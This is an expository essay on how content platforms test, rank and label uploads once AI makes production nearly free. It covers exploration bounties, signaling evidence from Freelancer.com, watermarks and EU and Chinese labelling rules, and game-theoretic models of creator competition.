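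The bounty can be expensive. With the values behind Nguyen's charts (ten guaranteed views, three successes to pass, a prize of 20 further views and a half share of revenue), the formula gives a bounty worth about 47 successful views, while the video would earn only about 17 in total. The bounty is so large because 98% of newcomers at the target quality pass, so a small improvement hardly changes their chances. Requiring six successes instead of three cuts the bounty to about 20, still almost as much as the roughly 22 the video would earn. A platform would probably pay less and accept a weaker incentive. Nguyen also works out how to divide limited views and cash between the two tools.

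This scheme helps beginners the most, but a flood of uploads would also hurt it the most, because the number of guaranteed views grows in proportion to uploads. Nguyen's model also assumes that each creator makes one careful choice about quality, while someone with an automated system can enter a thousand times. A video that only one viewer in ten finishes still has a 7% chance of getting at least three successes out of ten, so a thousand such videos would collect about 70 bounties. Zou and Xu make the same point about existing subsidies for new uploads: as production costs approach zero, nearly the whole subsidy becomes profit. Nguyen's model does not cover how creators choose between making one good video and a thousand poor ones.

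Platforms can also charge for early exposure. On Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts and videos, creators can buy extra showings through an auction, which ranks posts by the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. In *Guiding the Recommender*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 2,560 posts that creators had promoted once with 2,560 unpromoted posts, all from one week in spring 2025. They grouped the posts by click rate before promotion and followed them for two weeks afterward.

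Promoted posts that had started with low click rates got more than 200% more engagement than similar unpromoted posts, while those that had started with high click rates ended up with about 25% fewer clicks and showings. Liu and colleagues think the paid showings went to a broad audience that was less interested than the people the feed would have picked, and that this audience's weak response led the recommender system to rate the posts lower.

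This is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't assign promotion at random. Creators may pay to promote a good post after it has stopped spreading, and such posts would have done worse anyway. Liu and colleagues designed software that bids for the showings the recommender system would learn most from. They have tested it on past and simulated data, but not yet in the live auction.

Paid showings use the same viewers' time as free ones, so payment changes whose videos get tested without creating more attention. Payment discourages people from promoting a thousand poor videos, but it also favours creators with money.

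### Does testing have to fail?

Zou and Xu's limit holds for any platform that tests every upload equally and learns about quality only from viewers. The platforms above can do better, using methods that each affect the formula differently.

Thompson sampling, sensible priors and well-matched audiences get more out of each trial view, which raises c. But a 37% improvement per view, as at Google, would offset only a 37% rise in uploads, and a platform can't repeat the same improvement every year.

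Choosing which uploads to test has more potential, because N then becomes the number the platform tests, but it depends on how well the platform can choose. In the earlier example, 50 good videos made up 5% of 1,000 uploads. If uploads rise tenfold and the number of good ones doesn't, a filter that keeps 80% of the good videos has to reject 92% of the others to restore the 5%. If uploads rise a hundredfold, it has to reject more than 99%. None of these studies reports a filter's accuracy in a form that shows whether this is possible. Creators' track records and sales data from shops probably improve a filter more than the content of the item does, and they mainly benefit people who already have a record.

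| Remedy | Main cost | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a random subset | Most uploads get no test | Nobody in particular |
| Prior set below the current best item | Good newcomers start slowly | Items already doing well |
| Prior based on the creator's record | Beginners need more views to prove themselves | Established creators |
| Prediction from the item and outside data | Computing, and errors on unusual work | Work like past successes, sellers known elsewhere |
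| Better-matched trial audiences | Computing | Niche work, whoever made it |
| Guaranteed views and a bounty | Views for every upload, plus cash | Beginners, and mass uploaders |
| Paid promotion | Creators' money and viewers' time | Creators with a budget, weaker posts |

Established creators may gain even without a deliberate choice. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect accounts that already attract advertisers, since losing one to a rival costs more than overlooking an unknown talent. The best evidence against this comes from Pinterest, where the number of successful providers doubled while the platform tested only a chosen part of its uploads. But Pinterest's engineers were trying to reduce the advantage of old content, and a platform that didn't try might see the opposite.

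All these remedies depend on the test measuring something close to quality. Thompson sampling finds the videos with the highest completion rates more efficiently, but this doesn't help if people have learned to make poor videos that viewers finish. Nguyen assumes that creators can't manipulate their results. In Zou and Xu's toy model, a threefold rise in uploads cuts the share of good videos in the top layer to about 7% if all the extra uploads do just well enough on the tested measure to pass, but does almost no damage without that assumption. Adding trial viewers wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that these videos pass.

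This has happened before with cheap human labour. Zou and Xu recall Demand Media, which chose topics by the price of related search advertising and paid freelancers $15 to $20 apiece for articles and videos on them. In 2009 it produced more than 4,000 a day.

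## Judging quality when polish costs nothing

Viewers decide within seconds whether to keep watching an unfamiliar video, and the care that went into it used to be a reasonable clue to its quality. Smooth animation took days of work, and few people spent days on a video they expected nobody to like.

Economists call this kind of clue a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when people can trust one. In its example, an employer can't tell how able applicants are before hiring them. Less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and abler workers 2. Each unit of education costs the less able 1 and the abler 0.5, in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. An abler worker who studies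 ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it teaches nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works, because the less able would also study if it were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2.

Now suppose a new technology cuts the cost of education to a tenth. A less able worker who studies ends up with 1.85, so everyone studies. The qualification no longer shows who is abler, and the employer pays everybody the average. If half the workers are abler, the average is 1.5, and the abler workers do better than when they had to prove themselves. If only one in ten is abler, the average is 1.1, and they do worse. They gain only if they make up more than a quarter of all workers. Autor (2016), an economist at MIT, notes in his lecture notes that sending a signal can cost more than the information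 is worth to society. But where good work is rare, as it probably is among new uploads, good creators lose when the signal disappears.

The employer could restore the signal by requiring ten times as much education, as long as education still costs abler workers half as much as it costs less able ones. If the technology closes that gap by helping less able workers more, no requirement will separate the two groups.

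Production effort screened uploads in a similar way, although creators differed mainly in what they expected to gain. Suppose a five-day video costs its maker $1,000 in time and a successful one earns $3,000. A creator with an even chance of success expects $1,500 and makes the video, while one with a 1-in-20 chance expects $150 and doesn't. At 24 minutes a video, the fastest rate Zou's team could manage, the maker's time costs only $10, so it pays to upload anything with a better than 1-in-300 chance. But the old screen also kept out people without money or equipment, and it kept out some hits, since even record companies forecast badly.

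### Job applications on a freelancing site

The best evidence on how AI affects a costly signal comes from hiring, which was also Spence's example. On Freelancer.com, employers post short tasks, and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

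Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18 for how well they fitted the job post. Evidence that the worker had understood the particular job counted double, but it did not count if the worker had copied almost all of the text from another of their own proposals. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged just under a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Even with times this short, the same worker wrote a better-fitting proposal when they took longer, and workers who took longer were more likely to complete the job successfully once hired.

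Employers responded by giving less weight to proposal quality. Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by about $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth a price cut of about $15. Scores had also spread out by then, so the value of a single point fell by a larger proportion, from about $9 to a little over $3. A good proposal no longer predicted a successful job. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

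Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without any proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when employers have little besides price to judge by. Wages fell by 5%, but the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work from more able people to less able ones. The actual shift in hiring is probably smaller, because the simulation removes the signal entirely, while employers in 2024 still paid something for a good proposal.

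*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a more clear-cut change on the same site. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that writes a proposal for them. Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without the button and found that access made proposals more tailored, measured by how many keywords they shared with the job post. The gains were largest for workers whose earlier proposals were poorly tailored, which is the case where Spence's gap closes.

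After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a message from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the button. Employers couldn't tell which proposals those were, so they gave workers who still wrote their own much less credit for tailoring. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, though their data end in September 2023.

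The economist Bo Cowgill argues in the Empiricrafting podcast *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make skill easier to see under some conditions, and Cui and colleagues found a hint of this. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no change. A given worker was more likely to get the job when they spent longer editing the draft. One standard deviation more editing time went with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such applications. People may edit more when a job suits them, so editing may not explain the whole increase.

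A proposal also differs from a song or a video because the employer reads it only to learn about the worker. Viewers can enjoy smooth animation however little it cost to make. Cheap polish therefore does the most harm where polish used to be a sign of something viewers can't check, such as whether the maker of a health video had read the research. Buyers of stock photographs can see nearly everything they need, and they bought AI images in large numbers.

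### Software that reads for polish

Platforms increasingly use models to predict an upload's quality from its content, and polish can mislead these models as easily as it misled people. Galdin and Silbert's scores for job proposals show the risk. Among proposals sent a minute after the worker opened the job post, those written with the site's own AI tool averaged about 11, while the others, some of them probably written with ChatGPT, averaged about 8. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that workers spent longer on scored lower.

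This doesn't prove that the scoring model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is biased toward AI-written text. In a small check, its scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other, and the AI proposals were probably tailored more closely to the job post. A test of bias would compare human and AI versions with the same content. Even if the model is unbiased, a platform that ranked proposals by this score in 2024 would have put AI-written ones at the top without finding better workers. Freelancer.com ranks applications mostly by reputation and past performance, and doesn't use the text.

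### What 97% of listeners missed

Music listeners can't rely on their ears to identify AI-generated tracks. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of participants failed to sort two AI-generated tracks and one human recording correctly, which is probably worse than they would have done by guessing. Part of the difficulty was that all three clips were rock and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

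Three clips are too few for any general claim about music. Listeners might do better with a singer they know, or with a whole album. Still, the result shows that a professional-sounding recording no longer proves that musicians and a studio were involved. Nobody asked listeners to rate the songs, so the result is not evidence that they found the AI tracks as good.

According to Wendel's release, 71% were surprised by their result and 52% felt uncomfortable at not being able to tell. Four in five wanted labels on fully AI-generated music. Among streaming users, 40% said they would skip it without listening and 45% would like to filter it out, but 66% would listen at least once out of curiosity. The figures for skipping and listening add up to more than 100%, so some people said both, which is a good reason to distrust stated intentions.

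### Ratings and reviews

If polish means less, buyers can look at what earlier buyers thought. But written reviews have the same problem as job proposals. A review used to take someone a few minutes to write, and now a model can write a hundred different ones in less time. How useful a review is as evidence then depends on what else the reviewer had to do to post it.

Suppose a shop accepts reviews only from buyers, a book costs $3, and its author gets 70% of the price. The author loses 90 cents on each copy they buy themselves, so 50 five-star reviews cost $45. The harder part now is getting 50 accounts that don't look connected. On a subscription service, an account can borrow another book at no extra cost. By contrast, an employer on Freelancer.com can rate a worker only after a job ends, so faking a rating there means setting up a fake job and paying for it through the site.

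Star averages weren't very informative even when reviews were honest. AI books on Amazon have nearly the same star averages as other books, though far fewer people rate them. People who rate a book have usually chosen it because they expected to like it, so the average doesn't reflect how many people passed it over. The number of ratings is more informative, but it is also the figure that fake accounts can raise most directly.

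Users of Goodreads, a site for rating and discussing books, keep public lists of titles they consider AI slop, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. These lists warn other readers, but they take time to compile and can wrongly include a book by a human author, who then has no easy way to prove they wrote it.

### Track records and identity

Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. People who return frequently have a reason to be honest, since a bad job today can lose them work later. When signals in the work itself fail, buyers rely more on reputation, and both Freelancer studies found this. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22% after the AI tool arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued one standard deviation more reputation at $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in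 2024.

Reputation was a poor replacement for proposals. Everything employers could see about a worker, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. Most of the useful information had been in the proposals, and it didn't show up in other signals once proposals stopped being informative. Employers may have given reputation more weight only because it was the one signal left.

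This is hard on beginners. The share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84%. Feeds that rank by creators' past results put newcomers at the same disadvantage.

A track record also has to be tied to an identity, or a creator with a bad record can start again under another name. Platforms usually know the identity of the creators they pay, but readers don't, so the romance writer with 21 pen names looked to them like 21 authors. A platform could link the pen names in its ranking software without making the link public, so writers who use pen names for privacy would still have it.

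Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. The date of a work is an index if someone other than the creator recorded it. A song released in 1970 can't be AI-generated, and a detector found AI text in almost no Kindle books from before 2023. An old catalogue therefore has a guarantee of human origin that no new work can match, however good the new work is.

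### Signatures, watermarks and labels

New work needs some other proof of where it came from. Provenance means a verifiable record of who made an item and with what tools. The best-known standard for it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard attaches a record to a file of which camera or program made it and what later programs did to it. The record is digitally signed, so later changes to it can be detected.

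Anyone can remove the whole record, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing record doesn't show how a file was made. The standard is therefore most useful to people who want to prove how they made their work, such as a photographer whose camera signs each picture. It does little for a novelist, because a person can type out a chapter that a model wrote.

A watermark does the opposite by marking what AI made. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic will watermark the text of future Claude models and that other large developers will mark theirs. The watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a way that readers won't notice but software can measure. It adds nothing to the text and carries no information about the user.

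In one simple design, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into two halves, and the model favours one half. Suppose ordinary text takes about 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and marked text takes 60%. A marked text of 200 tokens would then have 120 favoured tokens where chance would give 100, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations. In a text of 50 tokens, the gap would be only 1.4. To make it as clear as in the longer text, the model would have to take 70% of its tokens from the favoured half, and the writing might suffer. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers.

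A watermark shows that a model was probably involved, but a missing watermark is very little evidence either way. Someone can remove the mark by rewriting the text by hand or passing it through a model that adds no mark. The mark can also be lost without any intent to deceive. For example, Zou's explainer videos come from a program written by a language model, and a watermark in the program's text wouldn't carry over to the pictures it draws.

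The simplest signal is a label based on what the creator declares. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they edited them heavily, but it doesn't ask about AI assistance. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon doesn't show the declarations to customers. A reader comparing two travel guides therefore can't use this information.

| Signal | What it proves | What it takes to fake | Use in late 2026 |
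| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track record | Earlier work went well | Fake accounts, or buying an old one | Common in ranking |
| Verified identity | A particular person is responsible | Someone else's documents | Common for payment, rarely visible to audiences |
| C2PA record | Which tool made the file | Hard to forge, easy to remove | Some cameras, editing programs and image generators |
| Watermark | A particular kind of model was involved | Little reason to fake one, easy to avoid | Spreading because of EU law |
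| Creator's own label | The creator admits to using AI | Silence | Many platforms, patchy compliance |
| Recommendation by someone trusted | That person thought it worth the time | Their reputation | Everywhere, but one person can judge only a little |

The first and last rows concern quality, and the others concern origin or responsibility. A platform that treats "made by a person" as a stand-in for "good" will promote dull human work over careful AI work.

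### What labels do to demand

Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk quotes from a Politico article, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, mostly those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

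If audiences behave the same way, labels could restore some of the reward for working by hand. AI images on the stock-image site are labelled and still sell, so a label doesn't necessarily eliminate demand. But Goldberg and Lam had no unlabelled AI images for comparison, so they can't estimate how many more would have sold without the label.

Any penalty for a label gives creators a reason to leave it off. Suppose a label reduces a video's views by 20%, and a creator caught without one loses all of them. Leaving the label off then gets more views on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Creators with an established account have more to lose than one video, unlike someone who opens a new account every week. Goldberg and Lam think that sellers on the stock-image site label honestly partly because they deal with the site repeatedly.

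Partial labelling can also mislead. In the AI Forensics audit, about half of the AI videos on TikTok had no label, and roughly one in seven unlabelled results was an AI video. Viewers who assumed that unlabelled videos were made by people would usually be right, but they would miss the AI videos whose makers had the most reason to hide their use of AI.

### Legal duties in the EU and China

Two duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act affect creators. Providers of generative AI systems must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the people or companies that use such systems in their work, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission defines a deepfake as an image, recording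 or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that tools which only assist with editing are exempt and that the EU is still writing common technical standards. By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed the voluntary code, which sets out ways to comply.

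These rules cover only a small part of what appears in feeds and shops. An AI-written romance novel isn't news on a matter of public interest, so its author doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote it. Disclosure isn't required for an AI-made cartoon of a dancing vegetable either, or for a song that doesn't imitate a real singer. The model's provider has to mark all three as AI-generated, but the mark is meant to be read by software, and someone has to choose to look for it.

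The law firm Covington explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's AI content isn't a deployer, because it has no authority over the system that made the content. The guidelines encourage platforms to keep the marks in place but don't require it.

China puts more of the burden on platforms. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and show users a notice if they find one. If they find none, the notice must say that the content may be AI-generated when the uploader declares the use of AI, or that it is suspected to be when the platform detects signs of it. A video app in China therefore has to sort uploads by origin before recommending them, while one in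 Europe doesn't have to check for the mark.

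## What creators choose to make when production is nearly free

Creators learn what pays from a platform's tests, labels and ranking formula, and they adjust what they upload. Economists and computer scientists study these adjustments with game theory. They specify what each creator can make, what it costs and how the platform distributes exposure, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no creator would gain by changing only their own. Nearly all the results are proofs or simulations about invented markets, and researchers have compared few of them with data.

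### A contest for exposure

Suppose a human creator and a creator who uses AI compete for a prize V, the income from all the views on some topic. The platform shares out exposure in proportion to the number of items each uploads. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests of this kind in 1980. The human pays c_h to make an item and the AI user pays c_a. If they upload x_h and x_a items, then

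human's profit = V × x_h / (x_h + x_a) − c_h × x_h

Each of them keeps uploading until one more item costs as much as it brings in. For the human, this happens when V × x_a / (x_h + x_a)² = c_h, and for the AI user when V × x_h / (x_h + x_a)² = c_a. Dividing one equation by the other shows that x_h / x_a = c_a / c_h, so

human's share of exposure = c_a / (c_h + c_a)

With equal costs they get half each. If an AI item costs a hundredth as much, the human gets 1/101, or about 1%. The table shows the results for a $10,000 prize when a human item costs $100 and an AI item costs $1.

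| Competitors | Items uploaded | Human's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two humans | 25 each | $2,500 each |
| One human, one AI user | 1 and 98 | $1 |
| One human, two AI users | 0 and 2,500 each | $0 |

With one AI user, the total number of uploads only doubles, because that user has no reason to make thousands of items to beat a rival who makes one. With two, the AI users compete with each other and upload 5,000 items between them. An extra item from the human would then earn about $2 and cost $100. In this case, the human uploads anything only if their cost per item is less than twice the AI users' cost.

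Ranking by quality helps the human. If the software gives a human item as much exposure as w AI items, the human's share becomes

w × c_a / (c_h + w × c_a)

If human work costs 100 times as much to make as AI work, the human needs a w of 100 to get half the exposure, and a w of 10 gets them 9%. In Amazon's Kindle store, books without AI text collect about 2.6 times as many ratings as comparable AI books. A w of 2.6 would give the human 2.5% of the exposure, yet books without AI text made up 72% of sales in the large sample of self-published novels, probably in part because readers follow particular authors. The cost gap may also be much smaller than a hundredfold for AI novels that find readers.

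The number of competitors can change too. Suppose anyone can enter by paying a fixed cost F, such as the time it takes to learn the tools and set up an account. If N identical creators enter, each earns V / N but spends most of it on making items, and has V / N² left to cover F. People keep entering until V / N² = F, so

N = √(V / F)

With a prize of $1 million a month and an entry cost of $100, 100 creators each receive $10,000 in revenue and spend $9,900 of it on production. If the entry cost falls to $1, 1,000 creators each receive $1,000. Creators as a group gain almost nothing, because in both cases they spend nearly the whole prize competing for it.

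The square root appears because creators who enter then compete on volume, which discourages others from entering. If each creator could upload only one item, N would equal V / F, and dividing F by 100 would multiply the number of creators by 100.

### When AI depends on human work

In the contest above, the AI user needs nothing from the human. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, assume the opposite. They write s for the total amount of human content on a topic and set the AI's output at

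α × s^b

where α measures how efficiently the model uses its training data, and b, between 0 and 1, how fast it improves with more. The audience for the topic also grows with s. If people stopped creating, there would be no AI content and hardly any viewers.

This makes the outcome much milder. When s is above 1, the AI's share of exposure can't exceed α / (1 + α), which is half when α is 1. Yao and colleagues prove that with many creators and a large audience, AI can reduce total human output by only a constant factor, however fast it learns. They call this symbiosis, but note that some individuals may still do much worse. The result also depends on AI output shrinking when people create less, but a model trained on existing novels will keep writing them even if authors stop.

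Yao and colleagues then let every creator use AI at no cost instead of working by hand. There is an equilibrium in which only the creators whose manual work costs the most switch to AI. If the number of creators grows faster than the audience, the share who switch approaches 100%. In simulations, a stronger AI reduced the total output and income of the people working by hand. But each person still working by hand earned more than before, and more than the AI users when the AI was strongest, because their weaker rivals had switched to AI.

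The simulations with several topics assume one independent AI competitor. In them, human creators crowded into popular topics until the AI reached a certain strength, then moved to niche ones, because the AI is strongest in topics where people have already made the most content. Artists working without AI on the stock-image site also moved into niches.

Some of these markets never settle. In an example with two creators, the first switches to AI, and the second responds to the tougher competition by making less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator returns to manual work. The second creator now switches to AI, and the cycle repeats.

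*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds similar instability when AI tools let every creator benefit from everyone else's work. If the platform divides exposure in proportion to quality, or gives it all to the best item, there may be no equilibrium. One solution is to cap each creator's share of exposure in advance and base their actual exposure only on that cap and the quality of their own work. A rival's good work can then only help them. But the platform would have to choose a cap for every newcomer, and Ohayon and colleagues prove that even approximating the best set of caps is computationally hard in general.

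Creators may also be able to stop a platform's own AI from using their work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that offers a fraction of its AI revenue to creators who let the AI use their work. Creators accept only if that fraction is larger than the share of exposure they would have if they refused. If the platform offers 10%, a creator who would otherwise get 15% of the exposure refuses, and one who would get 2% accepts. The platform therefore has the most trouble signing up the creators whose work would improve its AI the most.

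### One audience or several

Specialising is another way to avoid a contest. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each item by how good it is in several respects, such as comedy and science, and each user by how much they value each. The software knows all of this and shows every user the item that suits them best. Creators earn a fixed amount per user, and an item costs

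cost = (overall quality)^β

An item's overall quality is the length of the vector whose coordinates are its quality in each respect. The number β measures how steeply the cost rises with overall quality. Doubling overall quality multiplies the cost by 4 if β is 2 and by 16 if β is 4.

Suppose half the users want only comedy and half want only science. A video with one unit of either costs 1. By Pythagoras, a video with one unit of both has an overall quality of √2 and costs 2^(β/2). If β is 2, that is 2, the same as making two separate videos. If β is 4, it is 4, twice as much as separate videos. Creators therefore specialise when β is above 2. If the two groups have more similar tastes, specialisation starts later, at

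β = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their tastes. At 60 degrees the threshold is 4. The number of creators doesn't affect it.

Creators in this model make a profit by specialising. When they all make the same genre, competition drives their expected profit to zero. With two creators and two audiences that have nothing in common, each creator expects to keep 1 − 2/β of their revenue, or half when β is 4.

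If AI cuts every creator's costs by the same factor, creators make better items for the same money, but their genres and profits stay the same. When β is 4, a hundredfold cut makes items about 3.2 times better. AI has a larger effect if it changes how steeply costs rise with quality. If a model can make a video funny, accurate and beautifully drawn for little more than the cost of making it funny, then β falls, creators converge on one genre, and their profits disappear. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculated what creators would make for the users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and found that they would put more into whatever is cheaper to improve. If AI makes animation cheaper but not research, videos will probably have better animation and no better research.

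The model also shows how quality changes as more creators compete for one audience. In this table, β is 2, and a quality of 1 means an item costs as much to make as the whole audience is worth.

| Creators | Average quality of all items | Average quality of the best item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

When a hundred creators compete, most put in almost no effort because each has little chance of being recommended. Someone still makes a good item, and the recommender shows it to everyone, so viewers lose only a little. This calculation assumes that the recommender can identify the best item without testing any of them on viewers.

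### Aiming at the ranking metric

A real feed ranks by predicted engagement, so creators have a reason to aim for engagement directly, and asking people to send a post to a friend is much easier than writing a better post. At the weights X published in August 2026, raising a viewer's chance of copying a post's link by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising their chance of liking it by 40 points.

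Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who can invest both in quality and in tricks, such as misleading headlines or deliberate outrage. Both increase engagement. Quality benefits the viewer, while tricks annoy them and are cheaper to add. In the version of the model based on Twitter,

engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = quality − tricks / tolerance + baseline

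creator's cost = quality + g × tricks

Here g is the cost of a unit of tricks and is less than 1. Viewers leave if their benefit is below zero.

Suppose viewers have a tolerance of 2 and a baseline of 1, and g is 0.1. A creator who wants an engagement of 5 could make something with a quality of 5 and no tricks, which would cost 5 and give the viewer a benefit of 6. The creator could also combine a quality of 1 with 4 units of tricks, which would cost only 1.4 and give the viewer a benefit of zero. The creator chooses the second option because it costs less.

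Quality and tricks rise together because viewers put up with more tricks in a better item. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. In the chronological feed it was 0.09 overall and close to zero for non-political tweets. This is weak support, partly because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

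In this model, quality falls when tricks take more effort. Suppose being shown to a viewer is worth 1 unit of effort to a creator, so nobody puts in more than that. With the tolerance and baseline above, the highest quality anyone produces is 1 if tricks take no effort, 0.67 if g is 0.1, and 0 if g is 0.5. Creators have to use tricks to win the ranking, and the effort they put into tricks can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working them out.

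That conclusion depends on viewers knowing how much they will benefit from a video before they watch it. A viewer who discovers only after clicking that a headline was misleading has already added to the video's click count. In that case, making tricks cheaper could easily lead creators to use more of them without making better videos.

Cheaper production may not help even well-informed viewers. If AI made both quality and tricks ten times cheaper in the example, the best item would have a quality of 8.2 and 18.3 units of tricks, and the viewer's benefit would still be zero. Showing items at random would give these viewers a benefit of 1, because creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection beats engagement ranking whenever viewers are all alike and the baseline is positive. When there are two kinds of viewer, either method can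 do better.

Having different kinds of viewer can also reduce quality, because creators aim at one kind at a time and have less to gain from each. Immorlica and colleagues construct markets where tricks are free and there are N very different kinds of viewer. In these markets, the average quality that people consume is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. With ten kinds of viewer, these figures are 0.1 and 0.67.

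Nearly free production also lets creators optimize for a metric by trial and error, without understanding it, which isn't practical for someone who needs five days to make a video. Suppose a creator posts 100 versions of a video, their scores follow a bell curve, and quality accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores. The top-scoring version will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in score but only about 0.8 above average in quality.

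### Software that learns slowly

A creator who uploads regularly also has to consider how today's video will affect future recommendations. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, models a platform that picks creators by their past results because it can't judge a new upload before showing it. Standard learning algorithms give new results less and less weight over time so that one fluke doesn't change the rankings much, but this also means that a good video eventually does little to improve its creator's future recommendations.

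Hu and colleagues prove that creators' effort tends to zero as each result has less influence on later recommendations. Suppose a view tomorrow is worth 90% of a view today, a video's cost is proportional to the square of its quality, and a video of quality 1 costs as much as one recommendation is worth. If each result's influence is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, quality can't exceed 0.09 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.009 after a million.

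They also find a remedy, which is to stop recommending anyone whose quality ever falls below a set level. Creators meet the standard as long as staying on the platform is worth more than the effort, so the highest level that works is just under

(δ / P)^(1/c)

where P is the number of creators, δ is the value of a view tomorrow relative to one today, and c is the power in the cost formula. With the numbers above, the standard can be about 0.3 for 10 creators but only 0.03 for 1,000, because each gets fewer views and has less to lose. Hu and colleagues avoid this decline by giving creators different audiences and different standards, so that fewer of them compete for the same viewers.

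AI can raise or lower the standard. If it makes quality a hundred times cheaper and attracts a hundred times as many creators, the two effects cancel. If it makes only poor videos cheaper, the extra creators lower the standard, with nothing to offset them.

The threat of removal works in this model because the platform sees the quality of every upload afterwards and creators can't come back under a new account.

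### Payments can't restore the original mix

AI-generated content could also change the variety of what creators make, even if each item is as good as a handmade one. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes many creators and viewers who all want, for example, a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, but prefer different breeds and styles. Creators can make the picture they prefer at a cost c, or use a free picture from an AI model whose output doesn't quite match what viewers want. A picture earns more when few others are like it.

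Chaimanowong proves that if a platform can't tell how a picture was made, creators will always use AI to some extent, whatever the platform pays for each kind of picture. Suppose nobody used AI and the pictures matched the audience perfectly. All pictures would then earn the same from views, and the platform might add a bonus for some kinds. Someone who draws by hand gets the bonus for their kind of picture minus c, the cost of drawing it. Someone who uses AI gets the average bonus for the pictures the model produces, with no such cost. For everybody to keep drawing, each kind's bonus minus c would have to be at least that average, but the bonuses can't all exceed their own average by c. Some creators therefore switch to AI, and the model's tendencies distort the mix of pictures.

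In a small example, half the viewers and half the creators like cartoons, and the other half like watercolours. The AI model draws cartoons 90% of the time. Drawing by hand costs 50 cents, and a picture earns its creator $1 when the mix matches the audience. Likes for each kind of picture grow with the square root of the number of pictures of that kind. At equilibrium, 82% of creators use AI, and watercolours fall from 50% of pictures to 26%. Total likes fall by only 3%, so the platform might not notice.

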